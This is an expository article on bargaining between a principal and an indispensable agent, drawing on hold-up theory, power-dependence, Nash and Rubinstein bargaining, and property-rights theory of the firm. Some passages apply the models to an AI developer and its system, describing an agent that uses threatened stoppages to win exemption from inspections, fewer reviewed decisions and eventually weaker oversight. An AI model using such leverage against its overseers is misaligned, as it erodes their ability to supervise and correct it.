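# Mutual dependence between a principal and an indispensable agent

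## What does it mean for principal and agent to be locked in to each other?

In economics and law, a principal is a party that has another party, the agent, do work on its behalf. A company and its chief engineer are principal and agent, as are a monarch and a minister, or a navy and the shipyard that builds its ships. Much of the research on principals and agents deals with the difficulty of supervising an agent that knows things the principal does not and may shirk or serve itself. A different difficulty arises when the principal can see clearly what the agent is doing but still cannot do without it. Such an agent is indispensable, meaning that its loss would harm the principal far more than an ordinary replacement could make good.

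Being indispensable gives an agent leverage, the ability to change the other side's conduct by withholding something it needs or harming it. But an indispensable agent may also have no one else to work for. The US Navy is the only American buyer of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and Huntington Ingalls Industries is the only company that builds them. A power station that burns lignite, a brown coal too costly to haul far, usually stands next to the mine that supplies it, and the mine has no other customer. Economists call a relationship with only one possible buyer and one possible seller a bilateral monopoly. Each side must deal with the other. A similar relationship may develop between an AI developer and a system that it relies on and runs on its own machines.

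### How many possible partners become one

Most partners start out with alternatives. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the process by which they lose them, as competition among many suppliers gives way to dealings between one buyer and one supplier. As *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) describes it, many qualified suppliers may compete for the first contract. The winner then buys tools, trains staff or builds a plant to suit this one buyer. These are relationship-specific investments, meaning money, effort or learning that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. When the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders have no such equipment or experience and can no longer compete on equal terms. The winner cannot take its plant to another customer without a loss.

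In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson counted human skills, physical equipment, location, brand names and timing among the things that can tie parties to each other. Tadelis and Williamson point out that people who work together pick up knowledge and skills that fit only that relationship, without ever deciding to invest in it. For example, an administrator who learns on the job which files are unreliable and which officials return calls becomes harder to replace.

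Lock-in also depends partly on design, since the parties can often change a product so that it needs less specialized equipment but performs less well. A principal can therefore keep some of its freedom if it accepts worse service. But a supplier that avoids specialized equipment can still feel trapped if it has no other buyers. *Market-induced Asset Specificity* notes that suppliers often consider themselves vulnerable even when their investments are generic.

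Tadelis and Williamson argue that a long contract cannot fully protect both sides, because people cannot foresee everything that might happen or write down what each side would owe the other in every case, and courts are too slow and too poorly informed to fill the gaps well. When something unexpected happens and the stakes are large, a partner that has cooperated for years may find it worthwhile to insist on the letter of the contract, or to reopen it.

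### What each side stands to lose

Suppose an agent earns 100 and could earn 70 elsewhere. The principal gets 160 from the agent's work, so it nets 60 after pay, and it would net 20 with a replacement. The agent is 30 better off than if it left, and the principal is 40 better off than if it hired someone else. Each of these gains is a quasi-rent, the amount a party gains by staying instead of taking its next best alternative. The two quasi-rents total 70, and both are lost if the parties separate.

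Pay of 100 is only one of the figures that both sides could accept. The agent does better to stay at any pay above 70. The principal does better to keep the agent at any pay below 140, because at 140 it nets the same 20 that a replacement would bring. Outside offers don't determine the pay within that range, so it depends on bargaining. The principal might announce that it will pay no more than 75, and the agent would still be 5 better off than if it left. The agent might wait for a busy week and demand 135, and the principal would still be 5 better off than with a replacement. If the other side has already invested in the relationship, either move is a hold-up, which means using that side's lock-in to demand better terms.

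*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with the example of a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher at a price of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500 and keep the service, because the printer has no better offer. The $2,000 at risk corresponds to the agent's 30. Klein and colleagues use "quasi-rent" more broadly, for the $3,000 difference between the $4,000 a day that the printer earns after running costs and the $1,000 a day that the press would fetch if moved elsewhere. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at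 risk.

The printer can also exploit the publisher. A publisher with no other press quickly available stands to lose a great deal from any interruption, and the printer can take advantage of this by reporting breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which are difficult to disprove in court. Even a plainly illegal threat to pull out the press may work, since the publisher would suffer before a court could act. Klein and colleagues thought this explained why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers, which can wait for a printer in another city, generally did not.

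Hold-up can be costly even if nobody attempts it. The publisher may pay for standby presses it would not otherwise want, and firms in general may choose less specialized equipment to avoid getting locked in. Both precautions use up real resources, whereas a successful hold-up by itself only moves money from one party to the other.

### Why the story usually has one victim

Although both parties are exposed in the press example, most accounts of hold-up consider the exposure of only one. Che and Sákovics, in *The Hold-up Problem*, define it as a situation in which an agent makes relationship-specific investments and a trading partner can expropriate part of the return.

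Economists have a good reason for modeling investment by only one side. They mainly wanted to know why people fail to make investments that would pay, and one investor is enough to show it. In the simple model that Watson and Wignall (2010) analyze in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, only the seller invests, the court cannot verify the investment, and the two sides can renegotiate before they trade. Suppose the investment costs 60 and makes the product worth 100 to the buyer. A seller who expects to get only half of that value after renegotiation will not invest, although the investment would have left the pair 40 better off. A suitable contract can solve this problem in some cases. Watson and Wignall show that it works when the buyer takes the step that completes the trade, such as installing the product, and may fail when the seller does. *Investing in a Relationship* reverses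 the roles, so that the principal invests and the agent may capture the returns through later bargaining, but still only one side invests.

This does little harm in a study of underinvestment, but it is a poor guide to which side can pressure the other. Someone who looks only at the principal's 40 will conclude that the agent can dictate terms, and will overlook that the agent drops from 100 to 70 if its bluff fails. Looking only at the agent's 30 leads to the opposite mistake of thinking the principal is in full command, when losing the agent would hurt it badly. Leaving out the agent's exposure is the more serious omission when the agent is indispensable, because that exposure may be the main limit on its demands.

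Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, observed that two parties locked in to each other both want the relationship to continue, but each keeps its own profits and so will not readily agree to a change in terms. He expected changes in price to cause far more suspicion than changes in quantity. Every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer, who therefore has reason to doubt the seller's explanation for a price increase. A buyer who asks for a smaller delivery is easier to believe, because a locked-in buyer could not cheaply get the same product elsewhere. Mutual lock-in therefore leaves a good deal of room for cooperation, but it does not settle how the parties should share what they produce.

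### Power as the other side's dependence

Sociologists arrived at a similar picture by another road. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people powerful without saying over whom. Power, on this view, belongs to a relationship. One party's dependence on another grows with how much it wants the things that the other controls, and shrinks with how easily it can get them elsewhere, allowing for the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's rule is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

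P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B).

If quasi-rents roughly measure dependence, the agent in the example has power of 40 over the principal, because the principal would accept losses of up to 40 before it was better off finding a replacement. The principal has power of 30 over the agent. Emerson stressed that such power is potential. It shows only when one side demands something the other does not want to give, so a long and friendly relationship may reveal very little about either side's power.

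When two parties have equal power over each other, that power does not cancel out. Emerson compared a pair of casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the accomplices in a notorious murder of 1924. Both relationships could be balanced, but in the closer one each partner had great power over the other. Emerson therefore used two separate measures. Dependence imbalance is how much more one side needs the other. This difference between the two dependencies is one party's power advantage. Mutual dependence is how much the two sides need each other in total. Emerson measured it as the average of the two dependencies and called it cohesion. Gulati and Sytch (2007), in *Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence in Interorganizational Relationships*, use the sum, which is equivalent.

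The total at stake and the imbalance between the two sides can change separately. At the start the agent has 30 at stake and the principal 40, for a total of 70 and an imbalance of 10. Suppose that some years later the agent has become so good at this particular job that its work brings in 200, but its other skills have faded and it could earn only 30 elsewhere. Its pay is still 100, and a replacement would still net the principal 20. The agent now has 70 at stake and the principal 80. The imbalance is still 10, but the total has risen to 150, and a break would do far more damage to both.

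The agent's pay changes how the total at stake is divided between the two sides, but not its size. At a pay of 105 each side would have 35 at stake, while at 130 the agent would have 60 to lose and the principal only 10, so a better-paid agent is more dependent. This fits Emerson's account of how groups hold on to their most valued members. In his example, a group's dependence on its best member is 5 and that member's dependence on the group is 1, so the group offers prestige or money until the member's dependence has also risen to 5. The example rests on the assumption that people whom one group values highly would be welcome in others. That assumption fails for an agent that is invaluable to one principal and worth little to anyone else. Such an agent is heavily dependent even before the principal offers it any special reward.

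Emerson thought an unequal relationship could move toward balance in four ways. The stronger party can become more dependent, either because the weaker party rewards it or because it loses its alternatives, and this raises their total dependence on each other. The weaker party can instead become less dependent by learning to want less or by finding other sources of what it wants, which lowers the total. A principal worried about an indispensable agent could therefore restore the balance either by binding the agent more tightly or by needing the agent less, but these would lead to very different relationships.

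According to Gulati and Sytch, most later research studied the imbalance in dependence between the two parties and neglected their total dependence on each other. Their own survey covered the purchasing relationships of two major US carmakers. The carmakers did better when they and a supplier depended more on each other, partly because the two firms worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse when they had more power than the supplier. The study measured performance only from the carmaker's side, so it cannot show whether the suppliers gained as well. Piskorski and Casciaro suggest why more power might hurt the stronger party. They argue that as mutual dependence rises, disputes over fairness in unequal relationships reduce trade more and more. Eventually the stronger party gets a larger share of a much smaller gain and would have been better off with equal power.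 Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported this prediction.

Mergers also suggest that dependence between firms can encourage cooperation as well as extortion. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, studied US public companies between 1985 and 2000 and found that mutual dependence drove firms in different industries to merge, while an imbalance of power hindered mergers. But an agent with nowhere to go may be unable to merge, as firms can, or to find other partners over time, as many firms can.

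The hardest case is when only the principal's dependence grows. Suppose the agent's work becomes worth 320, while its pay stays at 100, its outside earnings at 70 and the principal's net from a replacement at 20. The principal would now lose 200 if the relationship ended, and the agent would still lose 30. By Emerson's rule, the principal therefore has exactly as much power over the agent as before. But to use that power by ending the relationship, the principal would have to lose 200 to make the agent lose 30, and the agent may well doubt that the principal would do so. This raises the question of whether the agent's dependence still restrains it.

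## How do two parties who cannot replace each other divide the gains?

If an agent could earn 70 elsewhere and a principal would pay up to 140 before turning to a replacement, they can agree on any pay in between. For a long time most economists thought that theory could not narrow that range, and that the outcome within it depended on bargaining skill. Game theorists have since offered more definite answers, which depend less on what each side would lose from a permanent break than on what happens to each side while they are still bargaining.

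### A range with no single answer

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. They have to settle how much Friday works and how much Crusoe pays. Many possible contracts leave room for improvement, for instance because Friday would gladly work another hour for a sum that Crusoe would gladly pay. Edgeworth looked for the contracts that leave no such room. Let P be Crusoe's satisfaction and Π Friday's, and let x be the pay and y the work. These contracts satisfy

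dP/dx · dΠ/dy = dP/dy · dΠ/dx.

At such a contract, both men would trade work for pay at the same rate, so no change would benefit both. This condition gives one equation for two unknowns, work and pay, so a whole line of contracts satisfies it. Edgeworth called this line the contract curve. Its usable part runs from the contract where Friday does no better than he would on his own to the one where Crusoe does no better than he would without Friday. Any move along this part of the curve helps one man and hurts the other.

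Competition shortens this range. Suppose there are two identical Crusoes and two identical Fridays, and both Fridays have terms close to the best they could hope for. One Friday can then offer to work for both Crusoes on terms that leave all three better off, and the other Friday has to accept less to get back in. When the terms strongly favor the Crusoes instead, they undercut each other in the same way. As more traders join, the range shrinks toward a single contract. A principal and an agent who cannot replace each other have no rivals, so the whole range stays open. Edgeworth thought the characteristic evil of this situation was deadlock, because both sides want an agreement but prefer different ones. He also expected more concealment and haggling than in an open market.

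### Nash's rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a way to pick one settlement from the range. Nash assumed that the bargainers are rational and equally skilled, and that each knows what the other wants. He then listed conditions the settlement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If their positions are interchangeable, they should do equally well. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Changing the units used to measure either party's satisfaction should not change the settlement either, because those units are arbitrary.

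The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured from what that party would have without a deal.

The rule becomes very simple when the two sides are dividing money and value each dollar equally. Suppose they have 100 to share. Without an agreement the principal would have a and the agent would have b. If the agent gets x, it gains x − b and the principal gains 100 − x − a. These two gains always add up to 100 − a − b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left:

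agent's share = b + (100 − a − b)/2.

It isn't obvious that real bargainers would end up there. Nash later described a game in which both sides name a final demand at the same moment. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that both get what they asked for if the demands fit within the total, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. An even split is stable in this game, but so is 90 to 10, because someone who expects a demand of 90 can do no better than ask for 10. The game therefore still allows Edgeworth's range of outcomes. Nash removed this range by making both sides slightly unsure how much there is to share, so that a larger demand brings a larger risk of no deal. If disagreement would leave both with nothing, asking for one more unit adds a tenth to the gain of the party getting 10 but only a ninetieth to the gain of the party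 getting 90, so the first has more reason to push and the second to give way. As the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

### Offers, counteroffers and the cost of waiting

In few negotiations do both sides simply make one demand at the same time. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein 1982) analyzes a model in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the second side makes the next proposal, and they continue to alternate with no limit on the number of rounds. Either side may call an offer final, but the other ignores this unless the side making the offer would have reason to stop bargaining after a refusal.

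The parties have a reason to agree quickly because delay makes any share worth less to them. Suppose they take turns proposing how to divide 100, and each round of delay makes a given share worth 10% less to both. Let x be the amount the proposer keeps. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and can keep x then, which is worth 0.9x now. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and has no reason to offer more. Since x + 0.9x = 100, the proposer keeps about 52.6 and the other party accepts 47.4 at once. If each round of delay reduces the value by only 1%, the proposer keeps about 50.3. When offers follow each other quickly, equally patient parties therefore split the total almost evenly, whoever proposes first.

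The more patient side gets a larger share, however. When offers follow each other rapidly, each side's share is proportional to the other side's discount rate. If the principal discounts the future at 3% a month and the agent at 1%, the agent gets 75 of the 100. Rubinstein proved that if each round costs each side a fixed sum instead of a percentage, the side with the lower cost takes everything when it makes the first offer, even if its cost is only slightly lower.

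The parties may also hurry because they fear that the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared this motive with impatience in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. In their second model, the parties don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is some chance that an outside event will end the negotiation for good. Both models lead to Nash's rule when the pressure to settle is very slight, but they require different values for a and b. If the parties mainly fear losing time, a and b are their dispute payoffs, which they receive while they go on arguing. If they mainly fear a collapse, a and b are what they would have after it.

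Suppose the two sides are dividing 100. A deadlock pays neither side anything, while a collapse would leave the principal with 40 and the agent with nothing. The agent gets 50 if only lost time matters and 30 if only the risk of collapse matters. If the yearly risk of collapse equals the rate at which both sides discount the future, the principal's 40 counts as 20, and the agent gets 40. An agent with no alternative is therefore in a weaker position when the relationship is fragile than when both sides expect it to survive any quarrel.

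### When a stoppage hurts the principal

In a strike, an employer and its workers stop dealing with each other temporarily but do not end their relationship. Binmore and colleagues say in their survey that the disagreement payoffs should then be what each side receives during the strike. An agent with no savings or other income receives nothing, so b is 0, and its share depends entirely on what the principal receives during the stoppage.

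If the principal can carry on at a reduced level, perhaps with stocks or a stand-in, and still make 40, an agreement adds only 60. The agent gets half of that, 30, and the principal gets 70. If the principal's work stops completely and it makes nothing, the agent gets 50. If the stoppage also does damage, by ruining equipment or driving away customers, the principal may lose 40. An agreement is then worth 140 to the two together, so the agent gets 70 and the principal keeps 30, which is 70 better than losing 40.

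The agent is equally poor in all three cases. Its share more than doubles only because the principal's position gets worse. The same formula can be written as

agent's share = 50 + (b − a)/2,

which shows that each unit of harm a stoppage does to the principal is worth half a unit to the agent, as much as an extra unit of income for the agent during the dispute. It also shows what a backup is worth. A principal that would lose 40 in a stoppage could train a stand-in so that it merely broke even. The agent's share would fall from 70 to 50, so the stand-in would be worth up to 20 even if the principal never used it. Ownership of the equipment can also change a and b, since an owner may be able to keep it running during a dispute.

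Nash's first paper assumed that neither side could harm the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to threats. Each side commits itself to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these commitments determine a and b. An agent might threaten an action that would make it lose 10 and the principal lose 40. If the principal believed the threat, the agent's share would rise from 50 to 65, even though carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than doing nothing. This result depends on the commitment being binding. Otherwise, the principal has to judge whether the agent would carry out the threat.

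### When a better offer elsewhere matters

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving for good. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, it has no effect unless it is better than what its holder would get from the bargain anyway. An agent that expects 50 from the current relationship has no reason to leave for 30, and the principal knows this. If the option is better, the holder gets exactly its value and the other side keeps the rest. The outside option therefore should not be put into the formula as the agent's b, though economists often did this.

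The two methods give quite different results when the parties would otherwise split 100 evenly and the principal has no outside option.

| Agent's outside option | Agent's share if the option counts only when it is better | Agent's share if the option is used as b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

In the earlier example, the agent could earn 70 elsewhere, its work is worth 160, and a replacement would net the principal 20. If neither side earns anything during a dispute, they split the 160 evenly and the agent is paid 80. Neither outside option affects the split, because both are below 80. Treating the outside options as disagreement payoffs would instead give the agent 105. If the work becomes worth 320, the even split gives the agent 160, although its outside option has not improved. The agent would lose 90 by leaving, but this does not lower its pay, because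 the principal would lose 140 by dismissing it.

A replacement can still protect the principal by limiting how much the agent can demand. If a stoppage would cost the principal 80, the formula gives the agent 90 of every 100 and leaves the principal with 10. But if the principal could make 20 by switching to a replacement, it would not accept less than 20, so the agent would get 80. Once the agent's share reaches 80, a more damaging stoppage would not increase it.

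Whether the rule holds depends on when a party may walk out. It holds if a party who wants to leave must first hear an offer from the other side, so that the other side always has a last chance to keep them. If a party can instead leave right after the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. Several outcomes then become possible, and in some of them the other side believes the threat. The survey also notes, as a concern, that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

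Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested two ways of treating outside options in the laboratory. The rule that options matter only if a bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere performed well compared with the usual practice of treating them as disagreement payoffs. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, later varied outside options, the cost of delay, the risk that the game would end and who moved first. The theory's exact predictions mostly failed, and many outcomes were wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behavior did tend to differ more between situations where the theory predicted a bigger difference.

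People also seem to use a strong position less than Nash's formula implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs, and in about a quarter of cases one person's was more than half of the total. Subjects still responded too little to their bargaining position. The three shares of 30, 50 and 70 are therefore a better guide to which way an agreement will move than to where it will end up.

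### Unequal patience in the laboratory

In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak try to explain puzzling results from experiments on patience. In one study, pairs bargained over 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each round. When the first mover's share kept 90% of its value per round and the other side's kept 50%, theory predicted that the first mover would get 91% of the money. With the two rates reversed, it predicted only 18%. But on average, the patient first movers got less than the impatient ones. Predicting equal payoffs in money fit the results much better than the theory did.

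Rubinstein's theory predicted the results very well when researchers replaced the percentage loss with a fixed cost per round. Players bargained over 30 shekels, and each round of delay cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. With some experience, the low-cost players generally got the extreme shares that the theory predicts.

Zwick and Mak think the difference lies in what the weaker side can do about its disadvantage. If the money shrinks by a percentage each round, a player can keep refusing until almost nothing is left and both end up equal. With fixed costs, every refusal leaves the weaker player further behind. A third experiment supports this. Players divided $20 at costs of $2.00 and $0.10 a round, and some pairs also had the right to quit, which left both sides with only the costs they had already run up. Among experienced pairs in which the low-cost player moved first, that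 player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the right to quit and in none of the games with it, although in theory the right should make no difference. The high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

An agent that would have nothing if it left may therefore still get better terms, because the principal wants to avoid provoking it. How far an agent resists depends on how much it would lose by doing so. In another experiment, two players bargained over 50 Hong Kong dollars, and refusing an offer cost one of them more than the other. The high-cost players were more willing to turn down a lopsided offer and ask for a fairer one, even at a loss to themselves, when refusing cost them less and cost the other side more. The low-cost players also demanded less when a refusal was expensive for them. The theory predicted that only which player had the higher cost would matter,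 but the size of the difference also affected how they played.

### Hidden costs and long disputes

In the basic models, the parties agree immediately because each knows exactly what the other stands to lose. Real disputes can drag on, and one reason may be that each side has to guess how much a stoppage would hurt the other. A principal that would suffer badly has good reason to pretend it could hold out for months.

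When one party doesn't know how much a dispute costs the other, waiting can prove that the other's cost is low. Suppose the two are dividing 100, and the agent loses 2 a week during a dispute but doesn't know whether the principal loses 10 or only 1. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, which the survey by Binmore and colleagues describes, the agent opens by demanding the whole 100 if it thinks the higher cost likely enough. A principal with the higher cost gives in. A principal with the lower cost waits ten weeks and then offers the agent nothing, which the agent accepts. The delay has to be this long so that a principal losing 10 a week would lose the entire 100 by waiting too. The wait costs the low-cost principal 10, leaving it with 90, and costs the agent 20.

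Economists disagree about how much delay this kind of uncertainty can explain. Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that, under certain assumptions, the delay almost disappears when the parties can make offers very quickly. The survey questions this result because it assumes that players' beliefs don't respond to much of what has already happened in the negotiation. The survey suggests that doubts about whether the other side is rational are at least as important.

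A better alternative can even harm the party that has it when the other party has private information. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. Buyers who value it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can break off talks and sell on the open market, these buyers can't wait as long, so the seller has more trouble telling them from buyers who value the good highly. The high-value buyers then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

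A dispute can also have several possible outcomes when nothing is hidden. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets both parties choose how to act in every period without an agreement, so a and b depend on their conduct. For example, an agent might keep working at half speed, and a principal might keep paying or stop. There can then be many equilibria instead of the single one in Rubinstein's model. The dispute-payoff formula works best when both sides know in advance what a deadlock will be like, and is less reliable when they can make it better or worse as they go along.

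### Terms other than money

Pay is often only part of what the parties negotiate. Edgeworth observed that Crusoe and Friday might also bargain over a share of the produce or the way the work is done, and that their interests would still be opposed along a line of possible contracts. Nash applied his rule to two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The rule selects this swap because no other gives a larger product of the two gains. The two valuations are on separate scales, so Bill's larger number does not mean he has done better than Jack.

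An indispensable agent may want more autonomy or less supervision. If the parties can also exchange money, the principal can grant such a wish whenever it is worth more to the agent than it costs the principal, and adjust the agent's pay. Suppose an exemption from inspections is worth 30 to the agent and costs the principal 10, raising the total gains from 100 to 120. If the two are equal bargainers and neither receives anything during a dispute, each ends up with 60. The agent gets the exemption and 30 in pay, instead of 50 in pay without it. An agent with low pay may therefore still have strong bargaining power.

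If money cannot change hands, the agent has to take its whole gain in another form. For example, a principal might make 100 when it reviews all of the agent's decisions and lose 0.6 for each percent it leaves unreviewed, while the agent cares only about how many decisions go unreviewed. Under Nash's rule, the principal leaves half of the decisions unreviewed if it would still make 40 in a stoppage, 83% if it would make nothing, and all of them if it would lose 40.

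Concessions of this kind can also affect the next negotiation. A principal that stops reviewing the work may lose track of how the agent does it and be unable to keep things running with a stand-in. If this reduces what the principal would make in a stoppage from 40 to nothing, the agent's share of the next 100 rises from 30 to 50. A pay raise strengthens the agent in a similar way only if the agent can save it to live on during a dispute.

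## What changes when the principal owns what the agent works with?

Who owns the equipment partly determines what each side can do during a dispute. If talks with a client fail, a carpenter who owns a workshop can take other jobs there, but one who works in the client's shop has to leave the tools behind, and the client can let someone else use them. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built the property-rights theory of the firm on this difference. The theory explains how ownership protects a principal and why that protection weakens as the agent becomes harder to replace.

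### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that no contract covers everything. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contract does not settle, and these powers are called residual rights of control. Their example is a power station beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If the coal turns out to be high in ash, a power company that owns the mine can order the miners to dig elsewhere. If the mining company owns the station instead, it can have the boiler altered to burn the ash-rich coal.

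*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership of an asset as a single right, the right to exclude others from it. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the machines and everyone else, while a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, machines included. Workers who will need the machines next year therefore have a reason to please the owner now, so owning the machines gives the owner some indirect control over the workers.

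Ownership also affects who is willing to invest. In Grossman and Hart's model, both parties invest and then bargain, and each ends up with what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, writes the condition for each party's investment as

½ u′(x) + ½ v′(x | A) = 1.

Here x is the amount the party invests, u is what the investment produces if the two sides work together, v is what it produces for that party if talks fail, and A is the set of assets the party owns. The party stops investing when another dollar would return only a dollar to it. That return is half of what the dollar adds to u plus half of what it adds to v.

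Suppose training costs the trainee 65 and adds 100 to the value of the joint work. It also adds 60 to what the trainee could make alone, but only if the trainee owns the workshop. An owner gains half of each amount, 50 + 30 = 80, and so pays for the training. A trainee who doesn't own the workshop gains only 50 and refuses, although the training would have left the pair 35 better off.

Two people cannot both have full control of the same asset, so protecting one side's investment exposes the other's. Moore credits Bengt Holmström with describing assets as bargaining chips, which are scarce and have to go where they do most good. Earlier writers had treated a merger as a solution to hold-up and attributed its drawbacks to other things, such as the limits of what one manager can supervise. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the same transfer of control causes both the benefit and the drawback.

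Grossman and Hart tested the idea on American insurance, where either the company or the selling agent may own the list of clients. If the company owns the list, an agent who works hard to keep clients loses the reward when the company raises its prices or lets its service decline. If the agent owns the list, the agent can move the clients to another insurer, but the company needs the agent's permission to offer them a new product. The theory predicts that agents will own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which customers renew often, but only about 12% in life insurance, where policies usually run much longer. The economist Howard Marvel attributed part of this pattern to companies tying agents to themselves to protect what they spend on advertising. Grossman and Hart replied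 that this does not account for the difference between life insurance and other insurance.

### A yacht, a chef and a tycoon

Hart and Moore extended the theory to larger groups, using the example of a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer rich enough to sail in those waters. The yacht also needs a skipper, but skippers are easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the cost of training, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon and would get 120, so the chef trains.

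In this example, the tycoon should own the yacht despite investing nothing. Hart and Moore prove more generally that if an asset raises the return on other people's investments only when a particular person takes part, that person should own it. The others have to reach agreement with the indispensable person anyway, and a separate owner would be one more party to pay.

When the agent is the indispensable one, this advice is the opposite of what a nervous principal would want. Hart and Moore were looking for the arrangement that gives everyone the best reason to invest, and a principal may sensibly accept less investment in exchange for more control. But their reasoning also casts doubt on how much control ownership would give the principal. If only the agent can use a machine, a principal who shuts the agent out is left with an idle machine. Hart and Moore found that if every party is indispensable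 to every asset, ownership has no effect on anyone's incentive to invest.

Splitting the ownership of assets that are useless apart makes matters worse. In another version of the example, other customers can also hire the yacht, and the chef owns the galley while the skipper owns the hull. The tycoon needs both of them to agree and gets only 80 of the 240 that the tycoon's planning would add. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the tycoon would get 120. The skipper would be no worse off, since the skipper needs the chef's agreement in either case. A principal that owns a plant is in a similar position to the owner of the hull if its agent owns the only software that runs the plant.

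### Skills that nobody can seize

A principal can own a workshop but not the skill of the person who works in it. Economists call such skills inalienable, because their holder cannot hand them over for good and can withdraw them at any time. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991; revised journal version, 1994) examines how this affects a bargain. The agent is an entrepreneur with a good project but too little money, and the principal is an investor who pays for the equipment, without which the entrepreneur can earn nothing.

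The entrepreneur runs the project and owes the investor a series of payments. The entrepreneur can walk out at any point. Control of the equipment then passes to the investor, who cannot seize the entrepreneur's savings or force the entrepreneur to work. The entrepreneur then proposes new terms. If the investor refuses them, it can either keep negotiating or permanently put the equipment to another use, which may involve replacing the entrepreneur. If they keep negotiating, each side has an equal chance of making the next proposal. If that proposal also fails, the equipment stands idle for a period before they start again.

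Neither side has an advantage in these talks, so they would split the remaining value evenly unless the investor's outside option, replacing the entrepreneur, were worth more. The investor's payoff is therefore

principal's share = the larger of L and R/2,

where R is what the equipment will produce with the agent and L is what it will bring in without the agent, after paying any replacement.

Suppose the agent and the assets together will produce 100, and the agent has no other employer. If the assets would be worth 60 with a replacement, the principal keeps 60 and the agent gets 40. If they would be worth only 20 with a replacement, each gets 50, the same as if they would be worth nothing. Ownership gives the principal more than an even split only if the assets would be worth more than half as much without the agent. That condition is hard to meet when the agent is indispensable, although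 an AI developer that owns both the compute and the weights has a claim on the agent's skill as well as its tools.

If a stand-in could make the same 20 while the two sides were still talking, that 20 would be a dispute payoff, and the principal would get 60 instead of 50. The earlier theory of Grossman and Hart treats whatever the owner would have without a deal as the starting point for the split. Moore lists this among the theory's weaknesses. David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998 that the theory's predictions can change radically under the outside-option rule. For example, an owner who trains may improve an alternative that it would never use, and this improvement adds nothing to the owner's share.

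The agent's freedom to leave can also hurt the agent. Suppose a project would produce 100 and cost 70 to set up, and its assets would be worth 20 without the agent. The principal knows it can recover at most 50, because the agent could walk out once the money is spent, so it will not invest the full 70. Unless the agent can contribute the other 20, the project never starts, and the two of them miss out on a joint gain of 30.

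A working relationship can break down for the same reason. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, two periods remain, and the agent would produce 2 in the first and 26 in the second. Without the agent, the assets would earn 8 in each period, so staying together would bring in 28 instead of 16. The agent can hand over the first 2, but it can credibly promise only 13 of the later 26, because it could walk out at the start of the second period and bargain for half. The principal can count on 15 if it keeps the agent and 16 if it doesn't, so it replaces the agent unless the agent has savings of at least 1 to make up the difference.

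The principal's protection usually shrinks with time. If the agent produces 10 a year for three years and a replacement using the same equipment would produce 6 a year, the principal can secure 18 at the outset, 12 after a year and 6 after two. The principal therefore needs to recover its money at least as fast as the equipment's value without the agent falls. Hart and Moore note that practical lenders likewise advise lending for long periods only against durable collateral.

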